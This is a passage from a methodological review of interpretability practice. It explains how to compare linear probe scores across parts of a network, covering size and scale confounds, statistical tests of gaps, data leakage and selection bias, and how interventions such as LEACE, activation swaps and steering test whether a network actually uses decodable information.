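Imagine two chunks in which every coordinate contains an object's position x, with a variance of 1, plus its own independent noise with a variance of 99. With unlimited data, the best linear probe averages the coordinates. Averaging divides the noise variance by the number of coordinates d, so

R² = d / (d + 99)

A linear probe for position scores 0.39 on a chunk with 64 coordinates and 0.84 on one with 512. Position is easier to read from the larger chunk, but the 0.45 gap comes entirely from size, so it doesn't show that the larger chunk specialises in position.

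With limited data, extra coordinates can lower a score instead. An unpenalised probe trained on n examples of normally distributed coordinates has an expected squared error of about

E · (1 + d / (n − d − 1))

where E is the error it would reach with unlimited data. If the best possible R² is 0.5 and there are 1,000 examples, the probe reaches about 0.47 on 64 coordinates and −0.03 on 512. A ridge penalty reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

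One remedy for unequal chunk sizes is to compress the larger chunk with principal component analysis until both have the same number of dimensions. Parveen and Zia did this to test whether chunk size explained the lower leakage from their separate concept groups, and the difference remained. They fitted the compression on training data only and kept 86.8 per cent of the variance.

They call this an imperfect control, and it can err in either direction. Compression can remove a faint variable, as it removed the artificial speed signal that Su and Zhang injected. But the 64 leading directions out of 384 may be more informative than 64 channels chosen without looking at the data.

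Researchers can also avoid compression by using random partitions. They compare the real gap with the gaps between random groups of the same sizes, much as Ziogas and colleagues did for selectivity. If the real chunks have 64 and 448 coordinates, the random ones do too, so any advantage of size appears in both. If the real gap is larger than all of 20 random gaps, its p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

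Size also affects summary scores based on single coordinates. Ziogas and colleagues found that DCI's disentanglement score rises with the number of dimensions even when the representation is random. On their artificial speech, wav2vec2's 768-dimensional representation scored 0.892, but compressing it to 192 dimensions with principal component analysis lowered the score to 0.383. Size alone doesn't explain the drop, because principal component analysis also rotates the coordinates and DCI is sensitive to rotation. On recorded sentences, compression raised the scores of two similar speech networks, from 0.351 to 0.433 and from 0.363 to 0.414.

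### Unequal scale and noise

Using the same ridge penalty for every probe unfairly favours chunks with larger numbers. Suppose chunk 1 contains x and chunk 2 contains x/10, and we train a probe on 100 examples of each with λ = 100. The shrinkage formula for faint variables gives an R² of 0.75 for chunk 1 and 0.02 for chunk 2, although both chunks hold the same information.

Researchers should therefore choose the penalty λ separately for each cell of the decoding matrix, using cross-validation within the training data and the same wide range of candidate values for every cell. Tuning the penalty doubled the untrained network's score on the cartoon scenes.

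Rescaling each coordinate to the same variance also helps. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) does this with means and standard deviations from the training data alone. The penalty still needs tuning, because rescaling also enlarges coordinates that contain only noise, and chunks of different widths may need different penalties.

A fair comparison corrects for noise from unequal measurement, but not for unrelated variation that the network itself produces, because that variation is part of what makes a variable hard to read. In Li and colleagues' beaker experiment, only the matched probes used an average over several words, which may have given them an advantage because averaging can cancel unrelated variation. Averaging over the same number of words for both sets of probes would have removed any such advantage.

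### Unequal target variables

Béna and Goodman's specialization index, (M − O)/(M + O), depends on the number of classes. In both rows below, the matched probe is 90 per cent accurate and the off-target probe does no better than chance, so specialisation is as complete as it can be:

| Task | Matched | Off-target | Index | Index after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 1 |
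| Ten classes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 1 |

The last column subtracts the chance level c from both scores first, which gives

(M − O) / (M + O − 2c)

Parveen and Zia subtract chance in the same way in their normalised excess. Their final lung-scan model has AUROCs of 0.694 and 0.685, which give a corrected index of only 0.02. Even perfect records of the six concepts would score 0.47, because the concepts are correlated.

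The corrected index is erratic when scores are close to chance. In a two-class task, a matched accuracy of 0.51 and an off-target accuracy of 0.50 give a perfect index of 1, while accuracies of 0.52 and 0.49 give an index of 3. The index is worth reporting only if the matched score is clearly above chance.

Unequal class frequencies also raise the chance level. Balanced accuracy removes this effect by making chance 1/K for any variable with K classes. To compare variables with different numbers of classes, researchers can rescale each score to (accuracy − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K), so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

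However, rescaling doesn't make variables equally difficult to decode. Suppose a chunk records only which quarter of the image an object is in, counting from left to right. A probe for the left or right half is always correct, but a probe for which of eight vertical strips contains the object is correct only half the time, because each quarter contains two strips. The rescaled scores are 1 and 0.43, although both probes read the same information. Comparing the same variable across chunks avoids this problem.

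A task can also be too easy to reveal a difference between scores. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) changed a year in each biography, then had the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct split the text into separate claims. The model sometimes copied the altered year and sometimes restored the true one. Probes trained on these claims distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of at least 0.98 at all 21 layers tested. The layers might still differ in how easily a probe can extract the information, but only a harder test, such as training on fewer examples or comparing description lengths, could show this.

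### When one score is significant and the other is not

Researchers often argue for a division by showing that the matched score is significantly above chance and the off-target score is not. That doesn't establish a difference between them. If the matched AUROC is 0.575, the off-target AUROC is 0.53 and each has a standard error of 0.03, the matched score is 2.5 standard errors above chance and the off-target score only 1. But the gap is 0.045, and if the errors are independent, its standard error is

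√(0.03² + 0.03²) = 0.042

The gap is therefore barely larger than its own standard error, and a gap of that size would often arise by luck.

The blog post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. Most researchers would treat the first as strong evidence and the second as no evidence. The p-values correspond to effects of 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors, but if they come from two identical experiments, the difference between the effects is only about 1.1 times its own standard error.

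Gelman and Stern pointed out in 2006 that the difference between a "significant" result and a "not significant" one is not necessarily significant itself. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, checked how often neuroscientists ignore this. Of 513 articles in five leading journals, 157 compared two effects in a way that could lead researchers to infer a difference without testing it. The researchers tested the difference correctly in 78 of these articles and made the error at least once in the other 79.

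In about a third of those 79 articles, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues were convinced that the missing test would have come out significant, so not all of the conclusions are wrong. One of their typical cases is the claim that an effect is specific to one of several brain areas. The claim that only one chunk carries a variable has the same form. Their warning seems to have had little effect. The survey *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that the error was as common in neuroscience a decade later, at least in comparisons of the sexes.

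### Testing the gap itself

The right test estimates the gap and its uncertainty directly. Both probes in a column of the decoding matrix label the same held-out examples, so their errors tend to coincide, and the test should use this. Let b be the share of examples that only the matched probe labels correctly and c the share that only the off-target probe labels correctly. With n examples, the gap in accuracy and its standard error are

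gap = b − c

SE = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

For example, the matched probe might be right on 800 of 1,000 images and the off-target probe on 760, with 70 images that only the matched probe gets right and 30 that only the off-target probe gets right. The gap is 0.04, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.02 to 0.06. Treating the two scores as independent would give an interval almost twice as wide, from 0.004 to 0.076. Error bars on the separate scores can't replace this calculation because, as Nieuwenhuis and colleagues point out, they don't show how the two measurements are correlated.

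R² and AUROC aren't simple averages over examples, so researchers usually need a bootstrap to get a confidence interval. They draw held-out examples at random with replacement, recompute every entry of the decoding matrix on that same draw, and record the gap or the interaction. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95 per cent of the recorded values gives the interval. Each gap needs its own interval, and so does the interaction.

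### What counts as a separate observation

Examples that belong together carry less information than their number suggests. If 1,000 tokens come from 50 texts, with 20 tokens each, and the probe's errors within a text have a correlation of 0.2, the tokens are worth only

1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 208

independent ones. The bootstrap should therefore draw whole texts. Yen drew whole people, since several claims could concern the same person. It hardly mattered there because the 67 claims of interest were spread over 63 people: an interval of 0.863 to 0.940 became 0.866 to 0.939.

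Treating related observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12 per cent of the papers in one issue of a leading journal and suspected it in another 36 per cent.

If a claim is about an architecture or a training method, each trained network counts as one observation. Testing one network on many held-out examples can measure its gap precisely, but doesn't show whether another random start would produce the same gap. Suppose five networks have gaps of 0.10, 0.07, 0.04, 0.02 and −0.03, each accurate to within 0.02. The mean is 0.04, but the 95 per cent interval over networks runs from −0.02 to 0.10. The first network almost certainly has a real gap, but the five together don't establish that the training method tends to produce one. Researchers should report the uncertainty over examples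 and over networks separately, or combine them by resampling networks first and then examples within each.

Training more networks doesn't always add as many independent observations. Parveen and Zia's 15 models of each kind came from five divisions of the data, with three random starts per division, so they compared models division by division. This gave an interval of 0.011 to 0.037 for the reduction in leakage from separate concept groups. They rightly call such intervals approximate, since any two training sets in five-fold cross-validation share three quarters of their examples.

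### Related examples in both training and test data

A faulty split can raise or lower a score. When the same ALS patients appeared in both the training and test sets, accuracy rose because each patient always had the same label. Yen's data had the opposite problem. The probes were trained on NQ-Swap, which has two versions of each question and its passage. One passage agrees with the usual answer, and the other contains a substitute that conflicts with it. The probe had to tell which version the model had read.

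Yen's original code assigned rows to the training and test sets at random. A test row often had a near-copy with the opposite label in the training set, so a probe that had memorised the copy gave the wrong answer. Held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. When both versions of each question were in the same set, accuracy was 0.56.

Such a score can fall far below chance. If 80 per cent of the rows are in the training set, about 80 per cent of the test rows have their partner there. A probe that only copies the label of the most similar training row gets all of those test rows wrong and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is about 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

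Subtracting two scores doesn't remove this distortion. A chunk that records the exact wording makes partners easier to recognise than a chunk that keeps only the general topic, so the faulty split affects the first chunk's score more. The subtraction can then show a gap where none exists, or a gap in the wrong direction.

Having related examples in both the training and test sets doesn't always change the conclusion. Goel and colleagues built 1,400 worked arithmetic problems from 500 originals, many of them with a planted error, and trained probes to detect the errors in five model variants. With ordinary cross-validation, the AUROC exceeded 0.98 at the best layer in every variant. The probes still detected the errors when the researchers held out whole original problems. In emotion recognition, Ziogas and colleagues found that holding out whole recording sessions instead of single speakers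 lowered accuracy by at most 0.021. Researchers can't know beforehand whether a shared source matters, so it is safer to keep everything from one source on the same side of the train-test split.

The same applies to preprocessing. If researchers fit rescaling or principal components on all the data before splitting it, the test examples influence the probe's inputs.

### Choosing the layer or the pairing afterwards

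The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If a variable is undetectable at all 21 layers and each AUROC has a standard error of 0.03, the best of 21 independent scores averages about 0.56. A researcher who reports the best-scoring layer as the matched chunk and a fixed layer as the off-target chunk would find an average gap of about 0.06 from noise alone. Scores from neighbouring layers are usually correlated, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

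Yen applied the probe trained on NQ-Swap, unchanged, to the claims from the biographies. It distinguished restored years from copied ones with an AUROC of 0.98 at layer 28 and 0.53 at layer 22. The interval for the difference was 0.35 to 0.55, so the gap is not sampling noise. But a probe is a direction in the representation, and 95 per cent of random directions at layer 28 scored between 0.09 and 0.91 on the same claims, so two arbitrary directions could easily differ by 0.45. The gap between the layers alone therefore doesn't show that the probe detects what it was meant to learn.

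Yen used Holm's correction to find layers where the probe did better than random directions. The correction multiplies the smallest of the 21 p-values by 21, the next smallest by 20, and so on. Only layer 28 passed, with a corrected p-value of 0.02, and it failed when the random directions followed the natural variation of the claims' activity. In a second comparison, between restored years and ordinary claims, layer 18 had an uncorrected p-value of 0.046, which would have counted as significant, but correction raised it to 0.93.

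A layer chosen for its accuracy on the training task may not be the best one for another dataset either. Yen's earlier procedure selected layer 20, where the AUROC on restored and copied years was only 0.63.

Goel and colleagues also chose the layer, and whether to use the last token or an average over tokens, by cross-validated AUROC. For their largest model, they picked the best of 66 combinations. The inflation from picking the best score can't explain a score above 0.98, but it could easily account for a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between two chunks. The remedy is to choose the combination on one part of the data and report scores from another, with the same number of combinations to choose from for matched and off-target chunks.

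Choosing the pairing after seeing the scores is worse, because it selects for the pattern being tested. If four chunks had no systematic relation to four variables, a pairing fixed in advance would have only a 1 in 24 chance of the highest total, but a pairing chosen for its total would always have it. With only two chunks, the chance for a pairing fixed in advance rises to one half, so success in one network is weak evidence without a test of the gap's size.

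Parveen and Zia guarded against such choices by writing down a criterion before each of their final experiments. One criterion required the upper end of the interval to be below 0 and at least four of the five data divisions to agree. They also discarded their separate test set of 183 nodules because they had looked at its results three times during development and then changed the procedure.

### Comparing brain regions

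Neuroscientists make similar comparisons using brain regions instead of chunks. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. In multi-voxel pattern analysis, a classifier uses the voxels of one region to predict what a person or animal saw. Each voxel pools the activity of many neurons, so the classifier can fail even when the neurons carry the information.

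Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, compared fMRI with recordings of single neurons in macaques. The monkeys looked at pictures of five men, according to Neuroskeptic (2015), a blogger who covered the study for *Discover*. The direction a face was turned could be read from both measurements, but the face's identity could be read only from the neurons.

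Dubois and colleagues concluded that fMRI decoding of a variable depends strongly on how the neurons that encode it are arranged. If neurons that respond to the same view lie close together, some voxels respond more to one view than to another. But if every voxel contains an even mixture of neurons that prefer one man and neurons that prefer another, it responds equally to both. Two regions could therefore carry equal information about identity and still differ greatly in fMRI decoding accuracy. Researchers studying artificial networks can read every unit, so they face this problem only when they average over units or token positions before training the probe.

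Regions also differ in how well a scanner can measure them. *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area* describes an experiment in which people saw two famous faces and two cups. The researchers used a special scanning sequence to get a better signal from a face-selective area near the front of the temporal lobe. Without it, weaker decoding there might have been caused by the scanner rather than the brain. They also checked that their variables were comparable, and found that participants performed the task about equally well for faces (92 and 89 per cent) and cups (94 and 90 per cent). As the title indicates, they could decode identity from fMRI, so the failure in macaques doesn't hold for every region, species and set of faces.

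Hupé (2015), in *Statistical inferences under the Null hypothesis*, found many errors of inference while reviewing brain-imaging studies of synaesthesia, and suspects they are common throughout the field. The usual way of presenting results may encourage these errors. In *Confidence Intervals for fMRI Activation Maps*, 83 per cent of 35 undergraduates shown a brain map inferred that one location was significantly more active than another, though the map alone could not show this. A map that colours only the regions with above-chance decoding can lead readers to make the same mistake about where the brain encodes a variable.

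## Does the network use what the matched chunk carries?

Suppose chunk 1 predicts an object's position, chunk 2 predicts its size, neither leaks, and the comparison is fair. Later layers may still not use chunk 1, since a network needn't use everything a probe can decode. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites 2021 work by Ravichander and colleagues, in which probes scored highly for properties a model didn't need for its task.

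Probes can also score similarly on two states that the network uses differently. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating a slow high-level state and a fast low-level one. On mazes, probes detected whether the network had found a valid path, with 95.7 per cent accuracy from the high-level state and 92.1 per cent from the low-level one. Rodrigues and Kang then replaced one state at a time with the same state from a different maze. For most of the run, replacing the low-level state lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points. Replacing the high-level state had little effect until the final step, when it lowered the share by 26 points.

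### Removing, exchanging and steering

Researchers test whether a network uses what a chunk carries by changing the chunk while the network runs and measuring how the output changes. They have three main ways of doing this, and a chunk with two units is enough to compare them. Let unit 1 contain x + n and unit 2 contain n, where x is an object's position and n is the brightness of the image. Assume x and n are independent and each has a variance of 1. The best probe for position subtracts unit 2 from unit 1, so its weights are (1, −1).

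The simplest way to remove a variable is to delete the part of the chunk that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − (h · w)w

where w is the probe's weight vector, scaled to a length of 1. In the example, both units then contain x/2 + n, and a new probe still predicts position with an R² of 0.2. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, therefore repeats the step with new probes until none of them beats chance. Here a second round sets both units to zero, which removes the position but destroys the brightness as well. A later method, LEACE, calculates the smallest change that leaves every unit uncorrelated with the variable. It subtracts x from unit 1 and leaves n in both units, so brightness survives.

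An exchange replaces the chunk with the same chunk from another input. It needs no probe and uses values that the network produces, but it also replaces everything else in the chunk. In the example, the network receives the other image's brightness together with its position. Ziogas and colleagues' exchange test on speech measured a probe's predictions, so it tested decoding, whereas a test of use has to measure the network's own output.

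Steering adds a multiple of some direction v to the chunk:

h′ = h + αv

The probe's weights are a poor choice of v because they show how to read position from the chunk, which can differ from how position changes the chunk. When an object moves by 1, only unit 1 changes, but adding (1, −1) also lowers unit 2. A later layer that reads brightness from unit 2 will then respond as if the image had become darker. Subtracting the average activity for objects on the left from the average for objects on the right gives a v that avoids this problem, since brightness averages out.

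Removing the information from the chunk tests whether the network depends on it, and swapping in a different value tests whether the output changes to match. Steering is weaker evidence that the network uses the information, because later layers may respond to a direction along which the chunk rarely varies on its own.

### The off-target version

An intervention needs an off-target comparison just as a probe does. If the network uses chunk 1 for position and chunk 2 for size, altering chunk 1 should change its answers about position but not its answers about size. If we checked only the answers about position, a change in them might just mean that any damage to the network changes its answers.

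*RAVEL* (2024) scores both halves of this test for facts in language models. Its Cause score measures how well an exchange changes the intended attribute, its Isolate score measures how well the other attributes stay unchanged, and a weighted average combines the two. *MIB* (2025) applies such a test to cities in the model Gemma-2 2B, where the exchange should change a city's country but not its continent or language. Exchanging the whole vector did not isolate the country, and accuracy was around or below 50 per cent. Exchanging only a subspace trained for the purpose worked much better in the middle layers.

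Li and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2021 with their beaker texts. They wrote two texts with the same initial contents. The first ended by emptying beaker 1 and the second by emptying beaker 2. They encoded both, then took the vectors for the first text and replaced those at the description of beaker 2 with the corresponding vectors from the second text. If the models use these vectors to keep track of the beakers, they should now continue as if both were empty, with no instruction to pour from, drain or mix either one. These are the percentages of continuations that fitted each condition:

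| Continuation fits with | BART, before swap | BART, after swap | T5, before swap | T5, after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaker 1 empty | 96.2 | 86.7 | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| Beaker 2 empty | 21.6 | 64.8 | 40.8 | 84.5 |
| Both empty | 20.4 | 57.7 | 37.9 | 75.4 |

Without any swap, the second text's vectors gave continuations that fitted both conditions only 16.1 per cent of the time with BART and 29.1 per cent with T5.

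The swap raised consistency with an empty beaker 2 by about 43 points in both models, and lowered consistency with an empty beaker 1 by 9.5 points in BART and 6.2 in T5. The effect was large where expected and small elsewhere, which is good evidence that the models use what these vectors carry. It is less clear what that is, because the new vectors came from a text that had just told someone to drain beaker 2, and they might record that instruction rather than the beaker's contents. Testing vectors from a text in which beaker 2 was only partly drained would help separate the two. The swap also replaced whole vectors, so it doesn't show that the models use the same directions as the probes. Li and colleagues note that they can't tell whether the models' mistakes come from errors in the encoded state.

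### When probe directions hardly matter

Rodrigues and Kang later removed the probes' directions themselves from the puzzle network's states and found small effects, similar to those of removing random directions. Yet removing the whole high-level state at every step lowered Sudoku accuracy by 19.3 points. The network evidently doesn't rely on the probes' directions more than on random ones, but it may still use the variables. A state has 512 dimensions, and the two-unit example shows how much can remain after one direction is removed.

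In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) divided a probe's direction into parts. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to label factual statements "True" or "False" incorrectly, and used an existing probe for whether a statement is true. They took 16,384 features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a combination of a few features out of many. They ranked these features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

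Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 per cent. Removing equally large sets flipped about 6 per cent if the features ranked high only for the probe, and 1 per cent if they were random. The first result is partly due to selection, since the researchers chose those features for their influence on the answer. On statements not used in the ranking, the figures were closer, at 12.2 per cent for features high on both lists, 8.5 per cent for those high only for the probe and 1.0 per cent for random ones. The features that ranked high only for the probe therefore have some effect on the answer, but their weight in the probe is a poor guide to how much.

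*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that probes could recover a concept's category across four language models, while control over the models' word predictions varied widely. Qwen3 14B often showed reasonable probe accuracy but weak control.

### Syntax probes and grammatical judgements

If models use the syntax that probes find, one might expect models with better probe scores to make better grammatical judgements. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this in 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Grammarians can draw a sentence as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. One of the study's three probes learns a matrix B for which

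‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of links between words i and j

The probe's score is the share of the tree's links it recovers. The grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

The probe's score explained about 5 per cent of the variation in grammar accuracy between models, which was not significant (p = 0.12). Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only the agreement of words such as "herself" with their antecedents was significantly related to probe scores, and only for two of the three probes. Even that relation may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained on similarities between word meanings also predicted success on a grammatical task involving irregular word forms.

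Agarwal and colleagues then compared probes and models sentence by sentence on four difficult sets. They checked whether the probe found the link that mattered, such as the one between a verb and its subject. In three of the four sets, one succeeded where the other failed on roughly 40 to 60 per cent of sentences for most models, compared with the 50 per cent expected from two unrelated coin tosses.

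This is strong evidence against using a probe's score to predict how well a model handles grammar. It is much weaker evidence that models don't use syntax, because the study included no interventions. All 32 models could use their syntactic information and still differ for other reasons. With only 32 models, a correlation would also have had to reach about 0.35 to be significant.

### Steering without decoding

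Nadaf's experiments show the opposite mismatch. For each of 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, Nadaf averaged a model's activity over 15 prompts with worked examples and over 15 without, and subtracted the second average from the first. Nadaf then added this difference, known as a function vector, to the model's activity as it processed a new prompt with no examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the vector at layer 4 produced the right capital 88.0 per cent of the time. Without the vector, applying the model's output layer to its intermediate layers ranked the capital in the top ten guesses at most 5.6 per cent of the time at any layer.

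Only three of the 72 combinations of task and model showed the reverse, a readable answer without successful steering, compared with the 10 described earlier. Nadaf had expected this to be more common. The steering figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best layer and the best of eight strengths, but this can't explain a difference of 82 points.

A likely explanation is that the vector carries an instruction rather than an answer. When Nadaf applied the output layer directly to the vectors, it produced mostly unrelated words, even for tasks where steering succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. The 28 layers after layer 4 can turn "name the capital" into "Paris", so the capital need not have been present where Nadaf added the vector. A claim that a chunk carries a variable and that the network uses it there needs evidence of both for the same variable.

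### Erasing the source of a cell image

The most direct test of whether decodable information explains a network's behaviour comes from medical imaging. *When Cell Crops Share a Parent* (Ghosh, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that classify cervical cells from small image crops, with several crops taken from each microscope field. Accuracy averaged 97.14 per cent when crops from one field could appear in both training and test data, and 96.18 per cent when they could not.

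Probes suggested an obvious cause. They could identify the field a crop came from 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent from the cell's class alone. Every field contains cells of only one class, so a network that recognised the field would know the answer. Ghosh and colleagues used LEACE to erase information about the field from the networks' final features and refitted the output layer. Probe accuracy fell to 5.4 per cent, which removes

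(25.1 − 5.4) / (25.1 − 1.2) = 82 per cent

of the signal above the floor. The advantage stayed at 0.93 to 0.95 points. Combining this with other ways of lowering the probe's accuracy, they estimated that a loss of 20 points in decodability changes the advantage by at most 0.1 points.

Colour did matter. In a separate experiment with training sets of fixed size, Ghosh and colleagues gave each test cell the colour statistics of an unseen field of the same class, and the advantage fell from 1.72 points to 0.46. The networks therefore seem to benefit from the look of a familiar field, but not through the information that the linear probes read. They caution that nonlinear or spatial information about the field may still account for the effect. The colour test also used the true class to choose the new field, so it doesn't identify what the networks learned.

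### How interventions mislead

An intervention meant to erase one property can change behaviour by altering another. Suppose position A and size B each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.6, and a chunk has one unit for each. The smallest change that erases position sets the first unit to zero and turns the second into B − 0.6A, which lowers the R² for size from 1 to 0.64. A network that reads only the size unit will now behave differently, and researchers may wrongly conclude that it was using position. Generating inputs in which position and size vary independently avoids this problem, as it does for probes.

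The altered activity may also be unlike the network's normal activity. *RAVEL* points out that most conceivable interventions set representations to values that no input produces. Setting a chunk to zero, for instance, is a drastic change if its units normally range from 5 to 10. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) adds that a more powerful intervention may change the target more completely but may also do more unintended damage.

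Both problems make the network seem more likely to use the variable than it is, whereas redundancy makes it seem less likely. If another chunk also holds the variable, removing it from the matched chunk may not change the network's behavior. The lack of effect then shows only that the network can do without the matched chunk's copy. Bogdan and Lindsey found such copies of a character's traits in the sentences about the next character.

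*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes checking interventions with separate validation probes. These measure completeness (how fully the intervention changed the target variable) and selectivity (how little it changed other variables). The erasure in the cell networks was good but incomplete, since 5.4 per cent is still above the floor. A random change of the same size provides a further control. Tiwari and colleagues also confirmed that the model still answered "True" or "False" every time, and that removing the shared features shortened the activity vector by only 5.7 per cent on average.

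### Harding's criteria

These tests bear on what it means for a network to represent something. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) draws on the philosophy of cognitive science and proposes three criteria. A pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information to perform its task, and the activity can misrepresent the property.

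A successful probe satisfies the first criterion. For the second, Harding requires an intervention that makes probes for the property less certain while leaving probes for other properties almost unchanged. The output must then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If the intervention removes the information about whether the subject is singular, the two should become about equally likely. A switch from "is" to "was" would change the model's behaviour but would not be evidence that it uses number.

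The third criterion calls for the reverse intervention. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that is the reason, changing the activity so that probes decode "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. Likewise, if a network places an object on the wrong side and the probe on chunk 1 gives the same wrong side, correcting chunk 1 should correct the network's answer about position without affecting its answer about size.

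Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than as a strict definition, and acknowledges that experiments can only approximate them. Nobody can test every probe that might resemble the way later layers read a chunk, or control for every other property.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that tying representation to a task makes the concept less general, and that the possibility of error needn't be a criterion. The first objection has some force, but results from the puzzle network suggest why the task matters. On Sudoku, freezing the high-level state early in the run lowered accuracy by up to 9.1 points, while freezing the low-level state made almost no difference. On mazes, the low-level state, rather than the high-level one, carried the path for most of the run. A description of what either state does for the network therefore has to specify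 the puzzle.

The criterion of error distinguishes a wrong value in the chunk from a later failure. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer found the right answer in 73.9 per cent of the cases where the model had given a wrong one, about 37 times the chance level. The model need not have lost the information after that layer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives the example of a model that computes a score for each possible answer and always picks the first answer. The second answer's score reveals the right answer exactly, so a probe can be correct on every one of the model's errors even though the scores still contain all the information the model needs.
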